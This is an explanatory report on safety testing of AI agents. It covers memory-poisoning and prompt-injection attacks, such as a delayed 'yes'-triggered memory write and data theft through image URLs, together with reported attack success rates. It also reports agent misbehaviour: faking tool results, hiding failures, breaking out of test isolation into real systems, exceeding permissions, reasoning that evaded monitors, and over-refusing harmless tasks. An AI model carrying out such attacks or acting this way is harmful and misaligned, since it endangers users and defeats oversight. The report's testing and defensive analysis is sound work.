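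In June he sent a more serious demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory contained instructions for ChatGPT to load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's words in the image's address. OpenAI had partly blocked this channel in the web version of ChatGPT in December 2023, but the macOS app still allowed it. Once the memory was in place, the app sent the attacker everything the user typed in every new conversation.

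OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the app closed the route by which the data left, but Rehberger noted that websites and documents could still plant memories. The security company Radware later found another way to use that weakness. In its *ZombieAgent*, instructions in a shared file enter ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then carries out the attacker's task before it answers each question.

Rehberger also tested Gemini, which Google had trained not to change its memory on a document's instructions. He got around this with a document whose instruction took effect only after the user gave an ordinary reply such as "yes", which Gemini treated as permission to save a false memory. He reported the problem in December 2024 and published it in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

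Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. In a statement in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, it argued that the attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document, and that memory had only a limited effect on a session. Gemini also displayed a notice whenever it saved something. But people often ask assistants to summarise documents that others wrote, so the trick is not difficult. The argument about impact is also weaker for an agent that can send email than it was for a chatbot that could only give bad answers.

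Attackers have already tried to poison AI agents' memory outside the laboratory. Automation Switch's *how ai agent memory gets poisoned* reports that Microsoft found 50 different attempts from 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026.

### Success rates in controlled studies

MINJA, an earlier academic attack, only requires the attacker to send queries to the agent. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), its inventors reported that they got their records into memory more than 95% of the time, and that the whole attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. The same paper describes the test conditions as largely idealised, so these rates are weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a finished product.

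In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false memories about the user in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. They then measured three stages of the attack separately: whether an assistant stored the memory, whether a later session recalled it and whether the assistant acted on it. The table shows results for three of the six models when the memory was meant to change an agent's actions and the later task was on a related subject.

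| Model | Stored | Recalled, if stored | Acted on, if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude was much safer than the other two, but almost entirely because it rarely stored the false memory. When it did store one, it acted on it in most cases. This matters if a product gains another way to fill its memory. For example, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic made it easier for new users to copy their histories from other chatbots into Claude. A false memory stored by a less careful assistant might enter Claude's memory that way.

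The recall rate fell sharply, to between 13% and 18% across the six models, when the later task was unrelated to the false memory. The software around the model also had an effect, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites, and 24 of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the result confirms that these attacks work on real products but doesn't show how often a new one would.

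*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four kinds of attack on AI agents that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026. In a study Zhang and colleagues released that month, the attacker sent one email and got no feedback. The attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this to the user and behaved differently in a later session. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

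These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. They wrote 200, placed each false memory directly in OpenClaw, and kept only the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour. If the attack had failed in all the discarded cases, the rate on OpenClaw would have been about 47%. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 did far worse here than in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, where it stored only 6.5% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions. The two studies used different attacks, planted memories and memory software, so neither figure describes the model in general.

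Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems in November 2026, using GPT-5.6 Luna in sequences of ordinary tasks. Four stored the attacker's instruction in at least 97% of runs. But the share of later tasks in which the agent followed the instruction ranged from 8% to 21%, mainly because some systems recalled it much less often than others.

Results changed again when the researchers improved the attacks and first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. With a system called Letta, the agent had carried out the instruction in about 15% of later tasks when the memory started empty, but it never did so with the added history. Testing with an empty memory can therefore make an attack look more dangerous than it is. With another system, Memora, the agent carried out the instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs, so a rate per task can make an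 attack look almost harmless.

### Harms that need no attacker

Suppose a user tells an assistant during a bad week that all her friends secretly dislike her. If the assistant saves this as a fact, it may treat it as settled in later conversations and give advice that deepens her distress. It would be safer to record that she felt this way on a particular day, or to store nothing. Live in the Future, a website, cites a 97% failure rate in tests of whether stored memories lead models to reinforce a user's biases. The site gives too little detail to show how often this happens in ordinary use, but the problem arises without an attacker.

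A team can test whether memory makes an assistant more sycophantic by writing pairs of conversations in which a simulated user expresses the same false belief or distress. In each pair, one assistant remembers earlier sessions and the other doesn't. If the assistant with memory agrees more often or challenges the user less, memory is the likely cause.

An assistant can also reveal a true memory in the wrong setting. It might mention a user's medical condition while helping plan a team lunch, when colleagues can see the screen. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) notes that chatbots with memory can seem overfamiliar when people mix work and personal chats. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project partly for this reason. A tester can check this separation by mentioning a distinctive private fact in one project, then switching to another project and giving the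 assistant tasks for which the fact would be useful but out of place.

Rules about what to store need similar checks. By default, Claude does not save health information or religious beliefs, and it never saves government identity numbers. But a user can reveal such information indirectly. For example, a saved preference for recipes suitable during chemotherapy discloses a diagnosis even if the note never mentions cancer.

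An agent's behaviour can also change gradually as it accumulates memories of its work. A customer service agent might record that customers who received refunds gave good ratings, and then start granting refunds that company policy forbids. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "misevolution" and reports that safety reminders gave only superficial protection against it. A team can test for this by asking the same questions after one, ten and fifty sessions, using a copy of the memory each time so that the original doesn't record the questions.

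### What developers tested before launch

Anthropic introduced memory in stages, beginning with business customers in September 2025. Its announcement, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, says the company designed the feature to avoid sensitive topics and would keep testing it before offering it more widely. The announcement includes no test results.

In October, Anthropic extended memory to individual subscribers and gave more detail about its tests. According to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*, the tests covered sensitive topics related to wellbeing and examined whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help users bypass safeguards. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* also mentions tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

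These are the right questions to ask about harms that don't involve an attacker, but Anthropic's statement did not include failure rates or the number of test conversations. It also did not mention false memories planted by a third party, though Anthropic may have tested for them.

The August 2026 announcement described a much larger change. Claude's chat and its agent, Cowork, now share a memory, which is on by default for individual users. Something Claude stores during a chat can therefore affect the actions Cowork takes later. The announcement explains how users can read, edit and delete memories, but reports no tests of the shared memory.

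Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes tests of resistance to prompt injection. A test like this covers memory only if it continues into a later session, so readers need to check where each scenario ends.

Outside researchers produced the ChatGPT attack results above, so those results do not show what OpenAI tested before it launched memory in 2024 or released later versions. As a precaution, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025 with memory switched off.

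### A three-stage test

A team can adapt Pulipaka's three stages to its own product. It should first fill the assistant's memory with realistic, harmless notes, because Yang's results changed so much when the memory was not empty. In the first session, a simulated user asks the assistant to summarise a document that contains a planted preference, such as sending copies of reports to an outside address the testers control. The testers then inspect the memory, since the assistant's reply may not show what it saved.

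Next, the simulated user runs ordinary tasks in new sessions, without the document. Some tasks should be related to the planted preference, some unrelated and some sensitive. The testers record whether the false note reached the model and whether the model acted on it. They should also run the same tasks without the note, because an assistant might recommend a certain brand anyway.

Suppose the team plants notes in 200 documents. The assistant stores 100 of them, recalls 80 of those in the next session, and acts on 32. The three rates are 50%, 80% and 40%, and multiplying them gives 16%, or 32 out of 200. The next table shows what happens if a safeguard cuts one of the rates to a quarter of its value. The last column is for five later sessions, each assumed to have the same independent chance of harm.

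| Safeguard | Stored | Recalled | Acted on | Harm in one later session | Harm at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16% | 43% |
| User must confirm each new memory | 12.5% | 80% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Assistant recalls only closely relevant notes | 50% | 20% | 40% | 4% | 17% |
| User must approve risky actions | 50% | 80% | 10% | 4% | 17% |

All three safeguards look equally good after one session. After five, confirming each memory protects best, because it can keep out false notes that could otherwise do harm in every later session. A test with only one later session would miss this difference.

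Some of these safeguards will not suit every product. If an assistant loads all its notes into every conversation, the recall rate is 100% by design, and only the other two stages can stop an attack. Asking users to confirm memories may also work less well than the table suggests, since most developers in Anthropic's approval study accepted a dangerous command. The team should test confirmation with real users and show them where each note came from.

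The team should also let the attacker adapt to each safeguard. In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 stored 95% of the false memories about preferences and behaviour when it had no protection. Adding optimised warnings to its instructions reduced this to 6.2%, but an attack designed with knowledge of the warnings raised it to 64.6%.

Multiplying the rates gives the correct combined rate only if the team measures each one on the cases that passed the previous stage. GPT-5.4's separate rates for agent actions multiply to 79%, but the highest combined rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report for any model is 66%. A gap like this can arise when researchers measure the stages on different samples, so a team should also follow some cases through every stage.

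Anyone comparing published rates also has to check how each paper defines them. Yang and colleagues use "retrieval success rate" for the share of later sessions that recall the planted instruction, and they count runs that never stored it in the total. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the same term means the share of stored memories that influence the agent's behaviour.

Finally, the team should delete the planted note and repeat the later sessions. An agent that acts on the note may save a record of what it did, which creates a new copy of the instruction. In Yang's improved attacks on a system called Graphiti, in 17.5% of the sessions where the agent recalled the instruction, it found it only in later copies. A user who deleted the original note would still have been exposed in those sessions.

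## Testing tools, browsing and computer use

An assistant with tools can buy things, send messages and change files, so its tests have to record what it did as well as what it wrote. An agent could forward the user's email to a stranger and still give a careful final answer. OpenAI added these abilities step by step in 2025. Operator could use a web browser, deep research could read many web pages and write a report, and ChatGPT agent combined the two. OpenAI published a system card for each, which together show how the tests changed as the agent gained new ways to act.

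### Operator

Operator, released in January 2025, processed screenshots of web pages and controlled a cursor and keyboard. Earlier that month, The Decoder wrote that concerns about prompt injection had apparently delayed the launch.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) groups the new dangers by source: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and hostile websites. Operator refused 97% of harmful tasks in a new test of illicit activities such as buying banned goods. But it was overcautious, accepting only 55% of the harmless requests in a standard test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

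OpenAI measured mistakes by giving a version of Operator without safeguards 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, and estimates that this reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That estimate depends on users noticing the mistake when asked to confirm. In a separate set of 607 risky tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time.

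The injection test had 31 scenarios, each containing an attack that had worked on an earlier version of the model. The attacks worked on Operator in 62% of scenarios with no protection, 47% with only written instructions to guide it, and 23% after OpenAI had finished its safety work on the model. Reviewers judged only one of the remaining failures truly concerning. Since OpenAI had picked attacks known to work, these rates are useful for comparing versions but do not measure how often Operator would fail on the open web.

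A separate program, the injection monitor, watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected an attack. It caught 76 of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. That is about one screen in 300, so a task that takes 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of a false alarm. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, users would see about 34 false alarms for each real one, and many would probably learn to ignore them.

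OpenAI also checked whether computer use gave the model dangerous capabilities. Operator completed 1% of tasks in a test of biological design tools, partly because it misread long DNA sequences on the screen. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, which was not restricted to a screen and cursor. OpenAI rated both risks as low, but the ratings depended partly on an awkward interface. A later product that let the model copy text through a command line would need a new test.

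In March 2025, OpenAI offered the model to selected outside developers, who could let it control a whole computer instead of only a browser. A prompt injection could reach files on that computer, and developers could change the system prompt in ways that made jailbreaks easier. OpenAI kept its existing checks and red-teamed the model again, but it gave no failure rates for these risks.

OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator in May. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that injections succeeded against the new version in 20% of the test scenarios, down from 23% for the old one. There were only 31 scenarios, so the difference is about one scenario. Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of risky tasks, up from 92%. OpenAI did not give this version a command line, even though the new model was good at writing code.

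### Deep research

Deep research searches the web, reads text, images and PDFs, and writes a report with citations. It can also analyse data by running short programs. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes two ways an injected instruction could do harm. It could make the model distort the report, for example by recommending the wrong product, or reveal private information, such as an access key the user had included in a question.

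OpenAI tested five attacks, including ones meant to make the model answer "hacked", advertise a website or translate something unrelated to the user's question. The table shows the combined results.

| Type of test | Successful attacks before mitigation | Successful attacks after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
| Text and images | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

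The improvement is large, and the first column shows why image tests were worth running. But none of the five goals was data theft, the more serious of the two harms. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those it tested.

To prevent data theft, OpenAI stopped deep research from constructing web addresses or visiting arbitrary ones, so an attacker could not get it to put an access key into an address and open it. The tool that ran its programs had no internet access. Such restrictions can protect private data even when the model follows injected instructions, but they need their own tests, as the July 2026 leak through Claude's page-fetching tool showed.

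Deep research also created a privacy risk from its own users, who could ask it to combine scattered public facts about a private person into a detailed profile. OpenAI wrote new training examples, blocked some requests and tested the model on 255 prompts about personal data.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with deep research's ability to work through many sources. It also added a terminal (a command line for running programs) and connectors to services such as Google Drive. An agent following an injected instruction could therefore reach more private data than before and had more ways to send that data out. OpenAI expected a successful injection to do more harm than in its earlier products as a result.

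The main injection tests used the visual browser, in which the agent works from screenshots. OpenAI based these tests on scenarios that red-teamers had found. The table shows how often each agent resisted the injections.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Does not leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
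| Does not fetch private data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than either version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the o3 version at resisting data theft. The largest drop was in the test where the agent had to find the private data itself, which is the test most relevant to a product with new connectors. OpenAI did not publish the number of scenarios, so some of the difference may be due to chance. ChatGPT agent resisted 99.5% of attacks in another test, which used artificial examples in a text-only browser, but a launch announcement that quoted only this figure would have been very misleading.

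All these scores are for the model alone, but the finished product also had monitors, confirmations and restrictions. A score of 67% therefore means that these other safeguards had to stop the remaining third of attacks, not that a third would have succeeded against a user. OpenAI gave no injection score for the complete product, so readers cannot check how well the safeguards worked together.

The results for actions were also mixed. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test, and before 91% of all actions that required it. But it refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for Operator with o3. It never shared sensitive data by mistake in eight manual tests, though so few tests could easily miss an uncommon failure.

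OpenAI launched the product with four main restrictions:

- Memory was off, so that an injection could not extract what ChatGPT had stored about the user.
- The terminal could download only images and certain datasets, such as official statistics, along with related information.
- The agent had to ask the user before actions such as purchases and emails.
- On sensitive sites such as email or banking, "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

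OpenAI wrote that it might revisit Watch Mode and the limits on memory and the terminal. Two of the four restrictions, confirmations and Watch Mode, carried over to Atlas, the browser OpenAI launched in October 2025, and OpenAI lists both among its controls. Fortune (2025) also reports a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials.

There is no clear public record of when OpenAI relaxed the limits on memory and the terminal, or which test results justified it. OpenAI's later *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent's defences but mentions neither limit. The missing record matters because switching memory on would give an attacker more to steal, and the agent had failed a third of the hardest theft tests.

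### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as a biological risk

OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology as a precaution because its previous models were already close to the threshold. Each model had improved only slightly on the last, but several small improvements could together cross the threshold. A team that compares each feature only with the previous version could miss this cumulative increase.

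Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent trained not to refuse. They found it could reduce days of research to minutes, which would especially help people who already had laboratory experience. It also gave wrong details that could set a partly experienced person back by months. The agent did better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks with tools.

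SecureBio saw one such failure when the agent could not install a biological design program. The agent wrote substitute programs and presented their output as results from the real software. A tester who read only the final answer might have recorded a success, so tool tests need to check the agent's actions as well.

OpenAI also tested whether the product, with its safeguards on, helped people who had scientific training but no background in biology. The participants took two quizzes about biological threats, one with ordinary internet search and one with ChatGPT agent. The average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on one topic, and 37.8% without and 36.9% with it on the other. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, so a moderate benefit remains possible. It also provides little evidence about the model without safeguards, which the High rating concerned.

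Red-teamers then tried to get round those safeguards. Sixteen people with relevant doctorates submitted 179 sets of conversations, and 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind these or decided, after review, that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three ways past some of its defences, but none past all of them. It warned that the product depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring could do much more.

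### How browsing contaminates capability tests

OpenAI gives "capture the flag" exercises as an example of how a browser can inflate test scores. In these exercises, a model has to break into a deliberately weak system and find a secret string. A model that finds a published solution can copy the string without breaking in.

Many cases are less clear. The model may come across part of a solution while looking for general advice, and nobody can tell how much that helped. It may also search for a solution and find only explanations of other exercises. OpenAI does not count this as contamination, and a real attacker could learn from such pages too.

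Switching off the browser, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent's main hacking tests, prevents the problem, but the results then don't cover the feature being tested. In biology, the main danger may be the ability to find and combine obscure sources, so it is better to keep the browser on and use unpublished questions. OpenAI found that browsing improved results somewhat on one such set, which covered practical laboratory knowledge.

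A team without unpublished questions can block sites that contain the answers and check the agent's browsing history for any it missed. It can also calculate the score with and without attempts in which the agent found answers online. Deep research stayed below OpenAI's High threshold for hacking even when OpenAI counted those attempts as successes, which was enough to settle the rating. The rating would have remained uncertain if the higher score had crossed the threshold.

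Browsing can also lower a score unfairly. ChatGPT agent did worse than o3 on a test of simple facts, partly because its more thorough research exposed possible errors in the answer key. Deep research lost marks on questions about people when it found newer information, such as the birth of another child. Testers therefore need to read a sample of the answers marked wrong as well as those marked right.

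### Atlas and the automated attacker

Operator and ChatGPT agent used a separate browser that OpenAI ran. In Atlas, the agent works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to many accounts. Soon after Atlas launched, one user demonstrated an attack in which clicking a button on a web page secretly replaced what was on the clipboard with a malicious link. Fortune notes that the harm could come later, when the user pasted the link. A test that stopped when the agent finished its task would miss that harm.

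Human red-teamers can try only a limited number of long attacks, so OpenAI trained a model to search for them. The attacking model writes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before choosing a final version. It can also see the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot.

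According to OpenAI, this system found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, including strategies that human red-teamers had not found. OpenAI used these attacks to retrain the Atlas agent and strengthen the safeguards around it. It published an example but no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

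### What OpenAI tests in 2026

OpenAI's cards have since become more detailed about agents. VentureBeat criticised the GPT-5.2 card for not separating injection results by surface, meaning the setting where an agent works, such as a browser or a coding tool. Anthropic had already separated its results this way. After GPT-5.6's release, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommended testing connectors, uploads and browsing tools as well as the underlying model.

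OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers injections in coding, tool use and computer use. The table compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on four agent tests, where lower figures are better.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one injection succeeds in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Harmful outcome in workplace tasks, without confirmation rules | 18.8% | 3.4% |
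| Harmful outcome in workplace tasks, with confirmation rules | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tries to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |

The first row comes from a set of 1,810 attacks assembled by Gray Swan. In OpenAI's automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The two results are compatible because the attacks differ and the attacker gets 15 attempts in Gray Swan's figure. OpenAI has dropped its older tests of connectors and search because recent models pass nearly all of them. None of these results can be compared directly with ChatGPT agent's score of 67%.

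The workplace tests use realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and files that are easy to confuse. In these tests, rules on when to ask for confirmation reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. But Astra leaked data in 4.3% of tests without the rules and 4.5% with them. A team that measured only the overall rate would not notice that the rules had failed to reduce Astra's leaks.

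Another test gives the agent a task that normally needs a web search but makes the search tool unavailable. Testers then check whether the agent discloses this in its final answer. In an updated version of the test, at the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of cases and Astra in 1.6%. Any team can easily build this test, and it would catch the kind of deception that SecureBio saw in ChatGPT agent.

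Later in September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents powered by Astra that keep working in the background and follow up by text message, email and Slack. They are a useful example of feature testing because OpenAI could run the same model in dots and in Codex, its coding product, so any difference in results came from the product around the model. With ChatGPT agent, the model and the tools had changed together.

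An agent that reads every incoming email gives an attacker many chances, so OpenAI sent dots 500 simulated emails per run, about a third of which were attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded over 100 runs. In a second test, an automated attacker revised a single email in response to the agent's behaviour and failed in all 2,638 attempts. Human red-teamers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and repeated some of the attacks, but acknowledged that some vulnerabilities remained in unusual conditions.

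The results were worse for long sequences of ordinary work. OpenAI gave dots a first task, several related tasks and then a final one, with different permissions along the way. With five related tasks in between, dots went moderately beyond its permissions in 8.6% of runs, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, it did so in 19.7% of runs. None of the violations was severe, but testing only single tasks would not have revealed the increase.

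Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that OpenAI held back a newer Astra model in September because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. In November, OpenAI released two other models, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises as better at computer use in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the service for outside developers. These models have their own card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the September results no longer describe OpenAI's newest agents.

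### Keeping tests away from real systems

While a chatbot that fails a safety test produces harmful text, an agent that fails one can harm people outside the test unless the testers have isolated it from real systems. Operator's red-teamers therefore built mock websites, databases and emails for some of their attacks.

Test isolation failed several times in 2026. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the models connected. They gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

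The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in capability tests. Anthropic also faulted the models for disregarding evidence that their surroundings were real. But it believes none of this would have happened if the partner's test environments had been isolated as intended.

An agent can reach systems outside a test environment even without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment in July 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

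Telling an agent to stay offline helps, but it cannot replace a technical barrier. The institute later placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet appeared to be available. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use more explicitly. Other AI models generated all the responses from the simulated internet, so nobody outside the test was at risk.

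A team testing a browser or terminal should block outgoing connections at the network level and check the block before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. It should use invented data and accounts with no real money, and have a monitor that can stop the agent. The monitor needs to check actions as well as reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, those that relied on the model's reasoning missed the most serious incident because that reasoning included a convincing argument that the model was in a simulation.

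Isolation makes tests less realistic, and a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. OpenAI reduced this problem by replaying 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A judge that compared simulated runs with the originals mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's actions raised serious concerns in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of its 34 tasks, Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

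Even in this test, Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of runs showed awareness that it might be under evaluation, compared with 0.76% across several models in the original work. Good results from an isolated test therefore leave some doubt about how an agent will behave on live websites, and its developer still has to monitor it closely when the first real users arrive.

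## Reading the results: what an attack success rate does and does not show

In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions could take over Claude Opus 5 while it worked on programming tasks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Both are attack success rates, and a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge the model. Anthropic gives both in the system card for Opus 5.

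### The choices behind the number

The rate per attempt is more useful for judging an attack sent once to many people, such as an email that reaches thousands of inboxes, while the rate per scenario is more useful when an attacker keeps trying against one target. The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes, which check incoming content for injected instructions, to Claude Mythos 5 in the same coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from 8 to 11. Changes this small may be due to chance, but a company could make the probes look slightly helpful or slightly harmful by reporting only one of the two rates.

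The success rate per scenario also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, since extra attempts can only raise it. Anthropic allows 200 attempts per scenario in its coding and computer-use tests but 10 in its browser test. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 browser scenarios. That is a much smaller share than in coding, but the browser attacker had far fewer attempts.

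Some attack success rates count only the attacks the model encountered. Anthropic reported such a rate, 1.4%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards in a browser. Excluding the other attacks is sensible, because an agent that gets lost before it reaches the hostile page hasn't resisted anything. But a user's overall risk also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack.

Developers also choose whether to test with safeguards on or off. Results without safeguards are useful for comparing models, and for companies that build products on a model and may not add the same protections. Users of the finished product need the results with safeguards on.

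The choice of attack surface can matter more than any of these factors. The table shows results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards.

| Surface | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Browser | 10 | 2.1% |
| Tool use | 100 | 21.7% |
| Computer use | 200 | 78.6% |

A company could truthfully advertise that this model resisted every attack in coding, but a customer could not infer from that whether it is safe to let the model control a desktop.

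The coding and computer-use tests differed in attacker as well as surface. Both used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, but Gray Swan had built a stronger version for computer use because the old one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. With extended reasoning off, the old attacker succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 7% of scenarios and the new one in 86%, so the attacker may account for much of the gap between coding and computer use.

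Many developers publish too little for readers to make even this comparison. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic gave injection results for four surfaces, OpenAI gave a single score, for connectors, and Google published none. OpenAI has since added results for coding, tool use and computer use.

### Eleven scenarios out of fourteen

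An attack success rate can depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the computer-use results for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning on, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards and 9.7% with them. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's July card reports 14 computer-use scenarios, and all the 200-attempt percentages in this test are multiples of one-fourteenth. So 78.6% is 11 of the 14 scenarios, and 57.1% is 8. The 17.8% is not such a multiple, so it must be an average over many attempts in each scenario.

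If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200. But in three of the 14 scenarios, every one of the 200 attempts failed, even though the attacker was refining its attacks, which should have made later attempts more successful. The scenarios must therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

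The next table shows one way this could happen. The chances are invented, but they produce totals close to the published ones.

| Number of scenarios | Chance per attempt | Expected to fall after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 14 | 18% on average | 2.5 (18%) | 6.1 (44%) | 10.9 (78%) |

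In this example, only four of the 14 scenarios have a success rate near the average of 18%. Attacks nearly always succeed in two scenarios and rarely succeed on a single attempt in five, while the other three are secure. A team with the individual results should look at the weakest scenarios first, because they may share a flaw that the team can fix. An outsider with only the average cannot tell whether the model is somewhat weak everywhere or very weak in a few places. They should not use the formula to turn a single-attempt rate into a rate for many attempts.

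Fourteen scenarios are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of all possible scenarios, 11 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 52% to 92% at 95% confidence, and 8 successes with about 33% to 79%. These ranges overlap so much that the drop from 11 to 8 is, by itself, weak evidence that the safeguards work. If only three scenarios changed and the safeguards did nothing, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all three would still favour the safeguards one time in eight.

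The rest of Anthropic's table provides better evidence. It covers three models, each with extended reasoning on and off, and the safeguards lowered both the single-attempt and the 200-attempt attack success rates in all six cases. The safeguards very probably help, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain. When a test has few scenarios, a useful safeguard can look harmful. In July, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios without probes and in 8 with them, although the share of successful attempts fell from 7.1% to 5.1%.

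Anthropic did not choose the scenarios at random, so the calculation leaves out another source of error. Anthropic also simplified the tasks and made sure the model could always find the injection, and it expects lower success rates in real use. Lower rates are plausible for most attackers, but the test cannot show how much lower they would be.

### No successes in 129 scenarios

Anthropic's July browser test of Opus 5 had 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

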